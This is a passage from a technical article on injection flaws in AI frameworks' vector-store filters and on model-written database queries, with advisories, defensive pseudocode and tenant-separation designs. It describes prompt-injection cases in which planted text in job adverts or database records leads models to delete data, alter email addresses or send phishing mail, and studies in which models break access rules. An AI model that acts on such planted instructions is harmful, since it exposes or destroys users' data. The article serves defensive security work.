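Spring AI, a framework for Java applications, had a flaw in a part of the filter that looks even less dangerous than a city name. In its `SimpleVectorStore`, the framework parsed a filter such as `city == 'Paris'` into a syntax tree, converted the tree into a line of Spring Expression Language, and evaluated that line once for each document in the store. This small language for Java programs can, in its unrestricted mode, refer to Java classes and call their methods.

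Cantina, a security company whose AI tool found the flaw, traces it to a difference in how the converter treated the two sides of a comparison. The converter escaped quotation marks and backslashes in the value, so "L'Aquila" was safe. It did nothing of the kind for the field name, which the filter's grammar allowed to be any text in double quotation marks. Suppose a store has a field called `guest's rating`. The converter would refer to it as:

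`#metadata['guest's rating']`

The name ends after "guest", and the evaluator tries to parse the rest as part of the expression. An attacker who chose the field name could therefore run code. Security Point Break's *Spring AI Patches Critical RCE Flaw in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) gives the vulnerability, CVE-2026-22738, a score of 9.8.

Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) lists as exposed only applications that pass user-supplied input as a filter's field name. Cantina includes any application that passes a user-influenced filter expression to this store, even if a model wrote the expression. Cantina's description is safer to follow for an agent, because a model that writes a whole filter also writes its field names, and a developer who reads Spring's notice may not think of those names as user input.

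Spring's developers could have made a smaller repair by switching to the expression language's restricted mode, which Spring's own documentation recommends for untrusted content. Cantina argues that this would only have reduced the impact, which seems right, because an injected field name could still have changed the condition and therefore which records matched. Versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 instead remove the expression language from the store's filters. The new code takes the syntax tree from the parser and looks up each field name directly in the document's metadata, so `guest's rating` is just a key that the document either has or lacks. The change covered only this store, and Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reports related flaws in the code that translates filters for other vector stores.

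Cantina's tool found the error by comparing how the converter handles values with how it handles names. A reviewer can do the same by hand by finding code that escapes one part of an expression and checking how it handles the other parts.

### The degree of control in each case

| Framework | What the model could supply | What evaluated it | How the developers repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel | A value | Python's `eval()` | Checks on the syntax tree and correct quoting |
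| Spring AI | A field name, if the model wrote the filter | Spring Expression Language | A direct evaluator in place of the expression language |
| Langroid | A whole expression | The `eval()` function of pandas | Cleaning of the input and warnings |

Semantic Kernel's case is the most avoidable of these. The tool only had to test whether two strings were equal, which the single line `record["city"] == city` would have done without an evaluator. Langroid gave the model more power than the other frameworks did, and its fix is the least complete.

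The affected stores in Semantic Kernel and Spring AI both hold their records in the application's own memory, which helps to explain the flaws. Unlike a full database, an in-memory store has no query engine of its own, so its developers must write one or borrow one, and the host language's evaluator is always available. They may also expect nobody to rely on the store. Security Point Break notes that Spring AI's documentation offers `SimpleVectorStore` only for testing or demonstration. But developers can put a demonstration into production without replacing its store, and Spring and Microsoft both scored the flaws as critical or nearly so.

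### Blocklist, allowlist or small evaluator

A connector that accepts conditions from a model can check them against a blocklist, check them against an allowlist before running them in the host language, or evaluate them with its own small program.

An allowlist of permitted operations is safer than a blocklist of dangerous names because both will have omissions, and those in an allowlist come to light safely. If a developer leaves out a harmless operation, a legitimate search fails, someone complains, and the developer adds it. With a blocklist, an attack that uses a missing name succeeds, and the developer may never hear of it. Blocklists are still tempting for urgent patches because they are quick to add and break few existing filters.

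kwutil, a Python utility library, has code that checks expressions against allowlists of node types and function names, much as the repaired Semantic Kernel does. The chief advantage of this approach is that developers can keep writing filters in a language they know, which may be why Semantic Kernel's team kept its lambdas.

Text that passes an allowlist of syntax-tree nodes still runs as Python, so every permitted construct must be safe in combination with every other. Even reading an attribute or comparing two objects can trigger a method that a record's class defines. If the list permits arithmetic, a short expression may also require an enormous calculation. The allowlist can't prevent attacks on the parser, because the tree it checks doesn't exist until parsing is finished. According to the documentation of evalidate, a Python library for checking expressions, a sufficiently large or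 complex string can crash the Python interpreter during parsing. The connector therefore has to limit the length of the text before parsing it.

A small evaluator reads the filter as data and evaluates it with a few comparisons that the developer has already written. Spring AI now works this way, as does the agent framework Embabel, whose *InMemoryPropertyFilter* tests conditions directly against maps of keys and values. Because the condition never becomes host-language code, an attacker has no string to break out of and can't use a value to reach the rest of the program.

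A small evaluator takes some work to maintain, because each new operator needs its own code, and it can have bugs. It may also match values differently from the database that later replaces the in-memory store, for instance on whether "paris" equals "Paris". These errors return the wrong hotels, but they don't give an attacker control of the server. Search filters rarely need more than a dozen operators, so the small evaluator is the best choice for them. An allowlist is second best, for frameworks that must keep supporting filters written in the host language, and a blocklist is useful only as an extra layer.

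A framework can adopt the small evaluator without changing the syntax its users know. Spring AI, for example, kept its filter language and parser and replaced only the code that runs after parsing.

### A small filter evaluator in pseudocode

The travel company's filter object allows six fields. The evaluator below first checks the object and builds a tree from it, then tests each record against the tree. `reject` stops the search and returns an error.

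```
MAX_BYTES = 4000
MAX_DEPTH = 4
MAX_NODES = 30
MAX_TEXT  = 100

ORDERED = {"eq", "lt", "lte", "gt", "gte"}
FIELDS = {
    "city":      (text,    {"eq"}),
    "price":     (number,  ORDERED),
    "rating":    (number,  ORDERED),
    "distance":  (number,  ORDERED),
    "pool":      (boolean, {"eq"}),
    "breakfast": (boolean, {"eq"})
}

function load(message):
    if size(message) > MAX_BYTES: reject
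    count = 0                        # shared by all calls to check
    return check(parse_json(message), 1)

function check(node, depth):
    count = count + 1
    if depth > MAX_DEPTH or count > MAX_NODES: reject
    if node is not an object: reject

    if keys(node) == {"op", "parts"}:
        if node.op is neither "and" nor "or": reject
        if node.parts is not a non-empty list: reject
        return Group(node.op, [check(p, depth + 1) for p in node.parts])

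    if keys(node) == {"op", "field", "value"}:
        if node.field is not in FIELDS: reject
        (type, operators) = FIELDS[node.field]
        if node.op is not in operators: reject
        if not valid(node.value, type): reject
        return Comparison(node.op, node.field, node.value)

    reject

function valid(value, type):
    if type is text:    return value is a string and length(value) <= MAX_TEXT
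    if type is number:  return value is a finite number, not a boolean
    if type is boolean: return value is true or false

function matches(tree, record):
    if tree is a Group:
        results = (matches(p, record) for p in tree.parts)
        if tree.op == "and": return all(results)
        if tree.op == "or":  return any(results)

    if record has no valid value for tree.field: return false
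    actual = record[tree.field]
    if tree.op == "eq":  return actual == tree.value
    if tree.op == "lt":  return actual <  tree.value
    if tree.op == "lte": return actual <= tree.value
    if tree.op == "gt":  return actual >  tree.value
    if tree.op == "gte": return actual >= tree.value
```

The size limit applies before the JSON parser runs, for the reason given in evalidate's warning. The other limits cap the work of evaluating a filter. Testing a filter of at most 30 nodes against 10,000 hotels takes at most 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 node visits, which an ordinary server can manage.

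A rejected filter has to stop the search, because searching without it would return every hotel. The number check excludes booleans because Python treats `True` as an integer equal to 1. The evaluator also has no "not" operator. A hotel without a recorded price fails the test "price at most 150", so a simple "not" would treat it as costing more than 150. A team that needs "not" should first decide how to handle missing values.

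### Five hotels

Take the request "city equals Paris and price at most 150". The model supplies this object:

```
{"op": "and", "parts": [
    {"op": "eq",  "field": "city",  "value": "Paris"},
    {"op": "lte", "field": "price", "value": 150}
]}
```

It has three nodes and a depth of two, both within the limits. `city` accepts text and `price` accepts a number, and both permit the operators the model chose, so `check` builds the tree. `matches` then gives these results:

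| Hotel | City | Price (€) | City equals Paris | Price at most 150 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal House | Paris | 120 | true | true | yes |
| Garden Hotel | Paris | 150 | true | true | yes |
| Grand Hotel | Paris | 210 | true | false | no |
| River Inn | Lyon | 95 | false | true | no |
| Hilltop Rooms | L'Aquila | 80 | false | true | no |

Garden Hotel matches because "at most 150" includes 150. In a real run, the evaluator can skip the price test for the hotels in Lyon and L'Aquila, because an "and" is false as soon as one of its parts is false.

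Now suppose a planted instruction changes the city to `Paris' PLACEHOLDER`, where `PLACEHOLDER` stands for any code an attacker might add. In the old Semantic Kernel filter, the quotation mark would have ended the string and Python would have parsed the rest as code. Here, `check` accepts the value because it is an 18-character string, under the limit of 100. `matches` then compares the whole string with "Paris", "Lyon" and "L'Aquila" and finds no match, so the search returns no hotels.

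The evaluator can do this without banning quotation marks. If the user asks for L'Aquila, the same comparison finds Hilltop Rooms without removing or escaping the apostrophe.

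## Search filters translated into a database's query language

The travel company's evaluator works as long as the hotel records fit in the application's memory. With millions of records, a connector normally leaves the filtering to a database, which accepts conditions only in its own query language. The connector then has to write part of a query, and the apostrophe in L'Aquila can again end a quoted value early, so that the database reads the text after it as part of the query.

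### One filter for many stores

Spring AI gives developers one filter format for all the vector stores it supports. A developer writes `city == 'Paris'` or builds the same condition through method calls, and the framework turns either into a syntax tree. A converter for each store then translates the tree into that store's query language. This lets a team change databases without rewriting its filters.

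The languages differ in the characters that mark where a value or a field name ends:

| Store | What the converter writes | What ends the value or name too early |
|---|---|---|
| MariaDB | `JSON_VALUE(metadata, '$.city') = 'Paris'` | An apostrophe in the value |
| PostgreSQL with the pgvector extension | `$.city == "Paris"` | A double quotation mark in the value |
| Redis | `@city:{Paris}` | A closing brace in the value |
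| Neo4j | `` node.`metadata.city` `` | A backtick in the field name |

An escaping routine that is correct for MariaDB does not work for Redis, so every converter needs its own, for names as well as values. In 2026, errors were found in the code that builds Spring AI's queries for a dozen stores.

### Values without escaping

The first two advisories appeared on 17 March. One concerned JSONPath, a small language for testing parts of a JSON document, the nested text format that holds each record's metadata. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), the framework inserted values into JSONPath queries without escaping them. Users could therefore bypass the filters that kept data separate between tenants (the customers or groups sharing a system).

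The security company SecureLayer7 found the flaw and traced it to the class on which Spring AI's converters are based. As SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-22729 JSONPath Injection in Spring AI's PgVectorStore* (2026) explains, the class had a default method for writing values that put double quotation marks around the text and did nothing else. A hotel called The "Old" Mill would come out as:

`$.name == "The "Old" Mill"`

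As with L'Aquila in SQL, the value ends too early, here after "The", and an attacker could add a second condition that matches other tenants' records. The PostgreSQL and Oracle converters inherited this method for values because they didn't define their own.

The other advisory covered MariaDB (CVE-2026-22730), where the converter mishandled apostrophes in the same way. Spring (2026) warned that attackers could run arbitrary SQL commands as well as evade the filter. SecureLayer7 found the flaw while reviewing a financial firm's internal assistant two weeks before launch. The firm relied on metadata filters to stop an analyst in human resources from retrieving Finance's documents. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-22730 SQL Injection in Spring AI's MariaDB Vector Store* (2026) describes a reproduction in which a request that should have returned one of three documents returned all three. Spring AI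 used the same converter to delete records by filter, and a single deletion request emptied the store.

The MariaDB search query used question-mark placeholders only for the embedding and the distance limit, and the framework pasted the whole filter in between them. SecureLayer7 suggests that the flaw went unnoticed because a reviewer would see the placeholders and assume the query was parameterised.

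Spring's fix added escaping to these converters and removed the default method for values, so a converter now won't compile unless it defines its own. The compiler doesn't check whether that method escapes the right characters, however, and some soon turned out not to.

### Field names and tags

Spring published two more advisories on 26 March. In Redis, a tag is a label that a search matches exactly. The converter placed tag values between braces without escaping them, according to Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026).

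The Neo4j flaw was in a field name. Neo4j is a graph database whose query language, Cypher, puts unusual names between backticks. The converter removed double quotation marks from the name and left backticks alone, as Spring's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026) reports, so it guarded against the wrong character. If someone had typed a backtick for the apostrophe in "guest's rating", the result would have been:

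`` node.`metadata.guest`s rating` ``

Spring titled this advisory "Server-Side Request Forgery", which means making a server send web requests on an attacker's behalf, but the text describes Cypher injection. Cypher injection can lead to such requests because Cypher can load data from a web address. Cantina's AI tool found both this flaw and the unescaped field names in `SimpleVectorStore`. The first repair changed only how converters write values, so it could not have prevented the Cypher flaw.

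### A query language inside another

On 31 March, the security company Tenable reported that the PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase stores were still open to injection. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026) shows how the new escaping fell short. In PostgreSQL, the JSONPath condition sits inside a longer SQL query, where apostrophes mark its beginning and end. With L'Aquila as the city, the repaired converter produced:

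`metadata::jsonb @@ '$.city == "L'Aquila"'::jsonpath`

Leaving the apostrophe in "L'Aquila" unescaped is correct for JSONPath, where an apostrophe between double quotation marks is an ordinary character. But the SQL parser reads the line first and ends the string after the "L", so even an ordinary search for this Italian city would have exposed the error. The code did not escape field names for either language.

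Tenable's test store held five documents from three tenants. A search that should have found one tenant's two documents returned all five, and a delete request with the same injected text removed them all. The test application built its filter through Spring AI's method calls and never joined strings itself. A careful developer would have preferred these calls because they look as safe as a parameterised query. The result also shows that SecureLayer7 was wrong when it stated in March that the PostgreSQL store offered no way to delete by filter.

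When one language is nested in another, such as JSONPath in SQL, the converter has to escape the value for the inner language and then escape the resulting condition for the outer one. Using parameters is simpler. The connector can send the whole JSONPath condition as a query parameter, so the condition needs no escaping for SQL. PostgreSQL's JSONPath functions also accept named values separately, so the condition can be the fixed text `$.city == $city` and the city needs no escaping.

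On 27 April, Spring published CVE-2026-40967, a general advisory on converters that failed to escape names and values. Its date and fixed versions match those in Tenable's report.

### Record identifiers

The next two flaws were in calls that delete records by their identifiers, where a developer may not expect a filter. Some stores delete a list of records by building a condition such as "identifier equals 17 or identifier equals 18". If the framework pastes the identifiers into that condition, an identifier can add a condition that is true of every record, and the call would then delete them all.

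Spring's *CVE-2026-40978* (2026) describes this problem in the store for Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, and its *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) describes it in the store for Milvus, a dedicated vector database. The title of the Milvus advisory mentions only data destruction, but Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051173* (2026) also lists disclosure. According to HeroDevs' *5 Spring AI CVEs Disclosed April 27, 2026* (2026), an attacker could read, change and destroy the contents of the Cosmos DB store.

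Identifiers are easier to check than most text. Many systems use UUIDs, which contain only hexadecimal digits and hyphens, so a connector can reject anything else before it builds a query. A valid identifier may still belong to another tenant, so a delete command needs a tenant condition too.

Spring published a further advisory in June, *CVE-2026-47835* (2026), on special characters in metadata filters for Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire. The table lists the effects of each flaw, as reported by Spring, the finders and *Spring Ai*, vuln.today's public list of the framework's vulnerabilities.

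| Published in 2026 | Store | Mishandled part | Reading | Deletion | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March (CVE-2026-22729) | PostgreSQL, Oracle | Value | Yes | Probably, in PostgreSQL | 1.1.3 |
| 17 March (CVE-2026-22730) | MariaDB | Value | Yes | Yes | 1.1.3 |
| 26 March (CVE-2026-22743) | Neo4j | Field name | Yes | None reported | 1.1.4 |
| 26 March (CVE-2026-22744) | Redis | Value | Yes | None reported | 1.1.4 |
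| 27 April (CVE-2026-40967) | Several, apparently including PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase | Field name and value | Yes | Yes | 1.1.5 |
| 27 April (CVE-2026-40978) | Cosmos DB | Record identifier | Yes | Yes | 1.1.5 |
| 8 May (CVE-2026-41705) | Milvus | Record identifier | Yes | Yes | 1.1.6 |
| 12 June (CVE-2026-47835) | Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, GemFire | Special characters in the filter | Yes | None reported | 1.1.8 |

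### Brackets lost in translation

A converter can escape everything correctly and still write the wrong condition. In November, vuln.today listed a flaw in Spring AI's converter for the Typesense search engine (CVE-2026-59442), which mistranslated conditions grouped with brackets. Suppose a filter means:

`tenant = A and (city = Paris or city = Lyon)`

Most query languages evaluate "and" before "or". If the converter drops the brackets, the store takes the condition as:

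`(tenant = A and city = Paris) or city = Lyon`

The search now returns every tenant's documents about Lyon, and a deletion removes them. This happens without any injection, so a test that tries only quotation marks and braces would miss the error. The Milvus converter also grouped conditions incorrectly, and in August Tzolov (2026) listed that fault among the ordinary bug fixes in *Spring AI 2.0.1 Available Now*. Such a fault is a vulnerability rather than a bug if an application uses the filter to keep tenants apart, which the framework's developers can't know.

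### Why the advisories came together

More people were searching Spring AI's code in 2026, with better tools, and the code itself probably did not get worse. Minella (2026), in *Spring and Security In The Times Of AI*, reports that Spring used to receive about 6.5 security reports a month across all its projects. It received 55 in March and 482 in April. Of the April reports, 370 came from Spring's own new scanning and 112 from outsiders. Many were duplicates or mistaken, including 37% of the findings from Spring's own scans. Of the flaws described here, AI tools found at least the MariaDB and Neo4j ones.

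Other frameworks with the same design have had the same problem. In June 2025, before Spring's advisories, MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025) recorded that several of LlamaIndex's vector store integrations let attackers read and write data through SQL (CVE-2025-1793). *CVE-2025-1793* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, scores the flaw 9.8 and lists versions from 0.12.21 up to, but not including, 0.12.28 as affected. A framework that supports many databases needs someone who knows the quoting rules of each, and contributors often write an integration for the one database they use. A framework with no such advisories may have had less scrutiny.

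### When a model can reach the filter

When Spring's filter advisories identify the source of the dangerous text, they refer to users or callers. None mentions a model. HeroDevs notes that CVE-2026-40967 does not affect applications that build their filters from constants. Adding a chatbot to such an application does not expose it to the flaw. A model can trigger these flaws only if the application lets it fill in part of the filter or supply an identifier.

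Many agents put model output into search filters. A self-querying retriever has the model write the filter, and even a plain `city` argument puts the model's text in a filter value. As with the notice on `SimpleVectorStore`, maintainers of an agent should read "user-supplied" as including model output. Spring's *CVE-2026-41863* (2026), on a flaw in how the framework saves files, uses wider wording and refers to "LLM-influenced" file names.

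The same applies to HeroDevs's exemption for Cosmos DB, which covers applications that create identifiers on the server and never expose them to users. If an agent's search results include each record's identifier and its delete tool takes one as an argument, the model supplies the identifier to the tool even though the server created it. An instruction planted in the model's input can make the model change the identifier before passing it on.

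A model also changes who receives the stolen data. A user who attacks the search directly reads the answer. If the instruction came from a planted document, the other tenants' records appear in the victim's conversation, and the attacker needs another tool, such as email, to get them out. An attacker who only wants to delete records doesn't need that second tool. A leak may be hard to notice in either case because, as SecureLayer7 observes, the model works the leaked document into a fluent answer and the user sees no error.

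### Placeholders for values, a fixed mapping for names

A placeholder can't stand for a whole condition, which is the reason SecureLayer7 gives for why the MariaDB filter had to be a string. But each value inside the condition can have its own placeholder, so the converter only has to return the text of the condition and a list of values.

A placeholder usually can't stand for a field name, such as the column to sort by, but metadata stored as JSON is a partial exception. In PostgreSQL, some operators accept a JSON field name as a parameter. This stops the name from changing the query's structure, but the model can still choose any field in the record, including one the developer meant to hide. Suppose each hotel record contains a confidential discount between 0 and 100%. A user who can filter on that field can test whether the discount is above 50, then above 25 or 75, and keep halving the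 range. Seven searches are enough to find any whole-number discount, since they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 values and there are only 101.

Names therefore still need the kind of fixed mapping to columns that the travel company already uses for `sort_by`. The company can keep the checking code from its small evaluator and replace only the part that tests records. The function below translates the approved tree into SQL:

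```
COLUMNS = {
    "city": "city",             "price": "price_eur",
    "rating": "rating",         "distance": "distance_km",
    "pool": "has_pool",         "breakfast": "has_breakfast"
}
SYMBOLS = {"eq": "=", "lt": "<", "lte": "<=", "gt": ">", "gte": ">="}
JOINERS = {"and": " AND ", "or": " OR "}

function translate(tree, values):
    if tree is a Group:
        parts = [translate(p, values) for p in tree.parts]
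        return "(" + join(parts, JOINERS[tree.op]) + ")"

    append tree.value to values
    return COLUMNS[tree.field] + " " + SYMBOLS[tree.op] + " ?"
```

For hotels in Paris at no more than €150, the function returns `(city = ? AND price_eur <= ?)` and the list `["Paris", 150]`. For L'Aquila, only the list changes. Every character of the SQL comes from the developer's three tables or from the function. The function puts each group in its own brackets, which prevents the mistake in the Typesense converter.

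Some stores accept a filter only as text, with no placeholders. A converter for such a store has to escape values, preferably with a function from the store's own client library, because its maintainers know the query language best. The fixed mapping for names works unchanged.

### A thousand documents and one tenant

Suppose a store holds 1,000 documents. Tenant A owns 200 of them, and 12 of those match the user's request. The filter "A and match" selects those 12 documents.

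Suppose someone injects "or anything" through the value of an ordinary field such as `city`. Because "and" comes before "or", the store evaluates the filter as "(A and match) or anything". The last condition is true of every document, so all 1,000 documents pass the filter, including 800 that belong to other tenants. The tenant condition fails even if the application set and escaped the tenant's name correctly, because the condition shares an expression with a value that someone else controls.

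If the system enforces the tenant condition outside the expression, as LangChain's separate developer filter does, the search stays within *A* no matter what the injection selects, so at most 200 documents can pass.

| Filter that the store applies | Documents that pass | Other tenants' documents |
|---|---|---|
| A and match | 12 | 0 |
| (A and match) or anything | 1,000 | 800 |
| A, enforced outside the expression | At most 200 | 0 |

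A similarity search normally returns only the few closest documents that pass the filter. If the limit is ten, an attacker needs at least 100 searches to read a store of 1,000 documents, but can choose the search text to retrieve the most interesting ones first. A delete command usually has no limit, so one injection can remove all 1,000.

The connector should also take the tenant's name from the session, as with the user's identity in the booking tools. In SecureLayer7's reproduction, which the company says follows the customer's code, the application took the department straight from the web request, so a user in human resources could have requested "Finance" and received Finance's document without injecting anything. Tenable's test application accepted the tenant's name in the same way. Correct escaping would not have helped in either case, because an ordinary name contains nothing to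 escape.

### Where to enforce the separation

A team can separate tenants with a metadata filter, with a separate collection for each tenant, or with a rule that the database enforces.

A metadata filter takes the least setup of these options, because all tenants share one collection and a new tenant needs no preparation. It is also the weakest, because every search and deletion has to include the condition, the converter has to translate it correctly, and one mistake exposes everyone's records. SecureLayer7's customer had neither a rule in the database nor a second check in the application to back up its filter.

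When each tenant has a separate collection, the connector uses the session to choose which one to search. A widened filter can match only the documents in that collection, which number 200 in the example. An attacker who can run arbitrary SQL may still read other tenants' tables if one database account can open them all, so each tenant should have its own account where practical. Thousands of small collections can be expensive to run, and documents that all tenants share must be either copied into each collection or searched separately. The design also suits companies better than departments, because a document that both Legal and Finance may read doesn't clearly belong in either department's collection.

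Under a database-enforced rule, such as row-level security, the database adds the tenant condition to every query from a given account or session. The rule can express overlapping permissions, and it also covers deletion if the team defines it to. Each query has to be linked to the right tenant, which takes some care when all users share one connection. Not every vector store offers such rules.

| | Metadata filter | Separate collections | Database-enforced rule |
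|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that "or anything" can match | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Documents that injected SQL can read | 1,000 | 200 with an account for each tenant, otherwise up to 1,000 | 200, unless the SQL can change the tenant or the rule |
| Main drawback | Every query and converter has to be right | Overhead, and poor fit with overlapping permissions | Setup, and limited support among vector stores |

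For confidential data, a database-enforced rule is the best choice where the store supports one, followed by separate collections with separate accounts. Metadata filters are still suitable for tasks such as limiting a hotel search to Paris, where a mistake only returns a hotel in the wrong city.

A team that can't restructure its store soon can add a check after the search. Before passing the results to the model, the connector compares each record's tenant field with the session's tenant and drops any that differ. With ten results per search, this adds almost no overhead. The check catches records from other tenants whether they got through because of lost brackets or injection, but it can't undo a deletion.

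### Conversation memory as a search filter

Chat applications often keep past messages in a vector store so the model can retrieve relevant ones later. Spring AI's `VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor` puts all conversations in the same store and finds the current one by filtering on its `conversationId`. It therefore separates tenants with a metadata filter, where each conversation is a tenant.

On 27 April, Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) disclosed that an attacker could inject filter logic through the conversation identifier and read other users' conversations, including any passwords in them (CVE-2026-40966). The flaw affects only applications that accept the identifier from the user. Its severity score is a moderate 5.9, which HeroDevs attributes to the attacker needing some knowledge of how the application stores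 its memory. This requirement offers little protection because the framework is open source and anyone can look up its storage format.

Escaping the identifier stops the injection, but the server also has to create the identifier itself and check that it belongs to the signed-in user.

Two related flaws in Spring AI could break the separation between conversations. The framework used to supply a default conversation identifier when the developer gave none, so users of such an application could share one memory. The fix described in Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) removes the default, and an application that omits the identifier now stops with an error. In August, Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026) reported that one search method in version 2.0.0 did not escape its values, though three others in the same class did.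 An attacker could use that method to read every conversation in the index. LangGraph, LangChain's library for agents that save their state between steps, has also had filter injection in its saved state.

Spring's developers wrote the faulty Redis method a few lines away from code that already used the correct escaping function. A rule that relies on each developer remembering to call such a function will eventually fail. The connector can avoid this by building all its queries in one function that accepts values only as a separate list and adds the conversation or tenant from the session.

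## Database queries written by the model

A translated filter is safe when the connector writes every part of the query except the values. But a filter can't express questions that need grouping and arithmetic, such as "Which city's prices have risen most since spring?", so many agents let the model write the whole query, in SQL or a graph language such as Cypher, and then run it.

### Why parameters do not help

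Parameters protect a query's structure, but here the model writes the structure, as with LlamaIndex's `NLSQLRetriever`. Suppose the model produces this text and sends the customer number separately:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?`

The placeholder prevents any customer number from changing the command, as intended. But the model chose the command, and the customer may have asked only for a list of orders.

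Older tools for detecting SQL injection fail for a similar reason. They look for user input that breaks out of a developer's template, but queries written by the model have no template.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, lists parameterised queries as a countermeasure to malicious model-written queries. That advice makes sense only if the developer writes the query and the model supplies just the values. But *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that developers then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

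### The prompt-to-SQL study

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro and Carreira, 2023) examines attacks that get a model to write a harmful query. The expanded conference version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), calls this prompt-to-SQL injection. The researchers built a job marketplace with a LangChain chatbot whose database account could run any statement on any table, and ran each attack 20 times against GPT-3.5.

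With LangChain's default prompt, the attacker could delete a table, change records and list every user's details just by asking the chatbot, and this worked in every run. The researchers then added rules to the prompt that forbade changes to the database and access to other people's data, but direct attacks still succeeded every time. To read another user's email address, for example, the attacker only had to claim to be that user.

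The indirect attacks used text planted in a job advert. One produced the false "no vacancies" answer. It worked in every run on a chatbot limited to one query per question and in 60% of runs on an agent that could make several. Another worked only on the agent. It replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the victim's password, then ran an ordinary query so the reply looked normal.

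The researchers repeated the tests on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and three smaller open models. Two of the small models were too unreliable to run as agents. The others were all vulnerable, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 made mistakes in the email attack after changing the address, either mentioning the change in the reply or repeating the update endlessly. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and required more elaborate prompts. All these models are now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

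The study's findings on real applications are less dated. Two security analysts spent up to three hours each per application and found at least one working attack in each of the five open-source projects they examined. Two restrictions did work, and both were enforced by the program, so they did not depend on the model following a rule. Dataherald's code refused any statement that would change data, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so a planted record could not trigger another.

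The researchers also built four defences for LangChain:

| Defence | What it does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Allows only statements that read data | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | Replaces a sensitive table with a subquery that selects only the user's own rows | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | Puts the user's data into the prompt, so that many questions need no query | Longer prompts; no time reported |
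| Guard model | Inspects query results for planted instructions before the main model reads them | 64 seconds for 60 results |

If the model wrote a query for everyone's orders, query rewriting would replace the `orders` table with `(SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5)`, so the outer query would receive only customer 5's rows. This works only if the rewriting code finds every reference to the table.

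The guard takes just over a second per result, even with a small classifier that reduces calls to the larger model. The paper reports an average of 0.43 seconds, which is more consistent with 150 results than with 60. The guard caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five. Many of those texts were model-generated variations on attacks the analysts had already written, so an attacker who writes new text to fool the guard should succeed more often. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2% is consistent with that result. The guard also runs after the query, so it cannot prevent the query from deleting data.

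### Tests on newer models

Later models still write queries that an attacker has planted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, ran 3,075 tests on six data agents, which answer analysts' questions by running queries and code. In one group of tests, they hid SQL in table cells and column comments. When they ran different models in the same agent framework, the attack succeeded in 48% of attempts with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, so the results are weak evidence that the models differ. The researchers also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply. Among the commercial services, Databricks blocked all of these attacks, while 24% succeeded against Google's BigQuery agent.

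Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang gave models a user's permissions in the prompt, followed by ordinary questions (*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, 2026). GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest set of databases and 17.8% on the hardest. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, did so in 50% to 73% of cases. These figures overstate the leakage, because they include cases where the model used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused.

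Hiding the forbidden columns worked badly for some models. When Fei and Yang showed GPT-5-mini only the permitted part of one set of databases, its violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It guessed the names of real but forbidden columns in about 144 of some 1,530 queries, up from 69. A hidden column is still readable if the database account has access to it. Fei and Yang therefore leave enforcement to the database and use the benchmark to measure how well a model works within its access limits.

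A harmless query can also return a record that contains a malicious instruction. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes tests by the security company Trend Micro on Pandora, an agent that classifies a question, writes SQL, runs it and summarises the result. In Park's example, a customer service employee asks about a purchase, and the record contains an instruction that someone planted in a feedback or delivery field. When the model summarises the record, it follows the instruction and emails colleagues a fake security notice with a link to a malicious site.

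The employee was allowed to read that record and the SQL was correct, so no check on the query would have prevented the attack. The step that summarises results should therefore not be able to send email.

### LangChain's graph chain

A graph database stores records as nodes and the links between them as relationships. LangChain's `GraphCypherQAChain` gives a model the graph's structure and a question, asks for a Cypher query, runs it and has the model explain the result. For a customer's orders, the model might write:

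`MATCH (c:Customer)-[:PLACED]->(o:Order) RETURN o`

The chain did not restrict queries to reads or to one customer's data, so anyone who could influence the question could have the model delete nodes or read another customer's records (CVE-2024-8309). *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of several flaws in frameworks that ran model-written queries with minimal filtering. It adds that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way remain rare.

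LangChain's fix requires developers to opt in by setting `allow_dangerous_requests` before the chain will run. If they don't, the error message includes an instruction to restrict the database account's permissions. Once the option is on, the chain still runs any query the model writes.

This is a reasonable fix for a general framework, because LangChain's maintainers can't know whether an application should be able to delete nodes. But it moves the work to the application developer, and a vulnerability scanner that compares version numbers will report the problem as solved. A reviewer who finds this option in an application should next check the database account's permissions.

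### LlamaIndex's SQLite component

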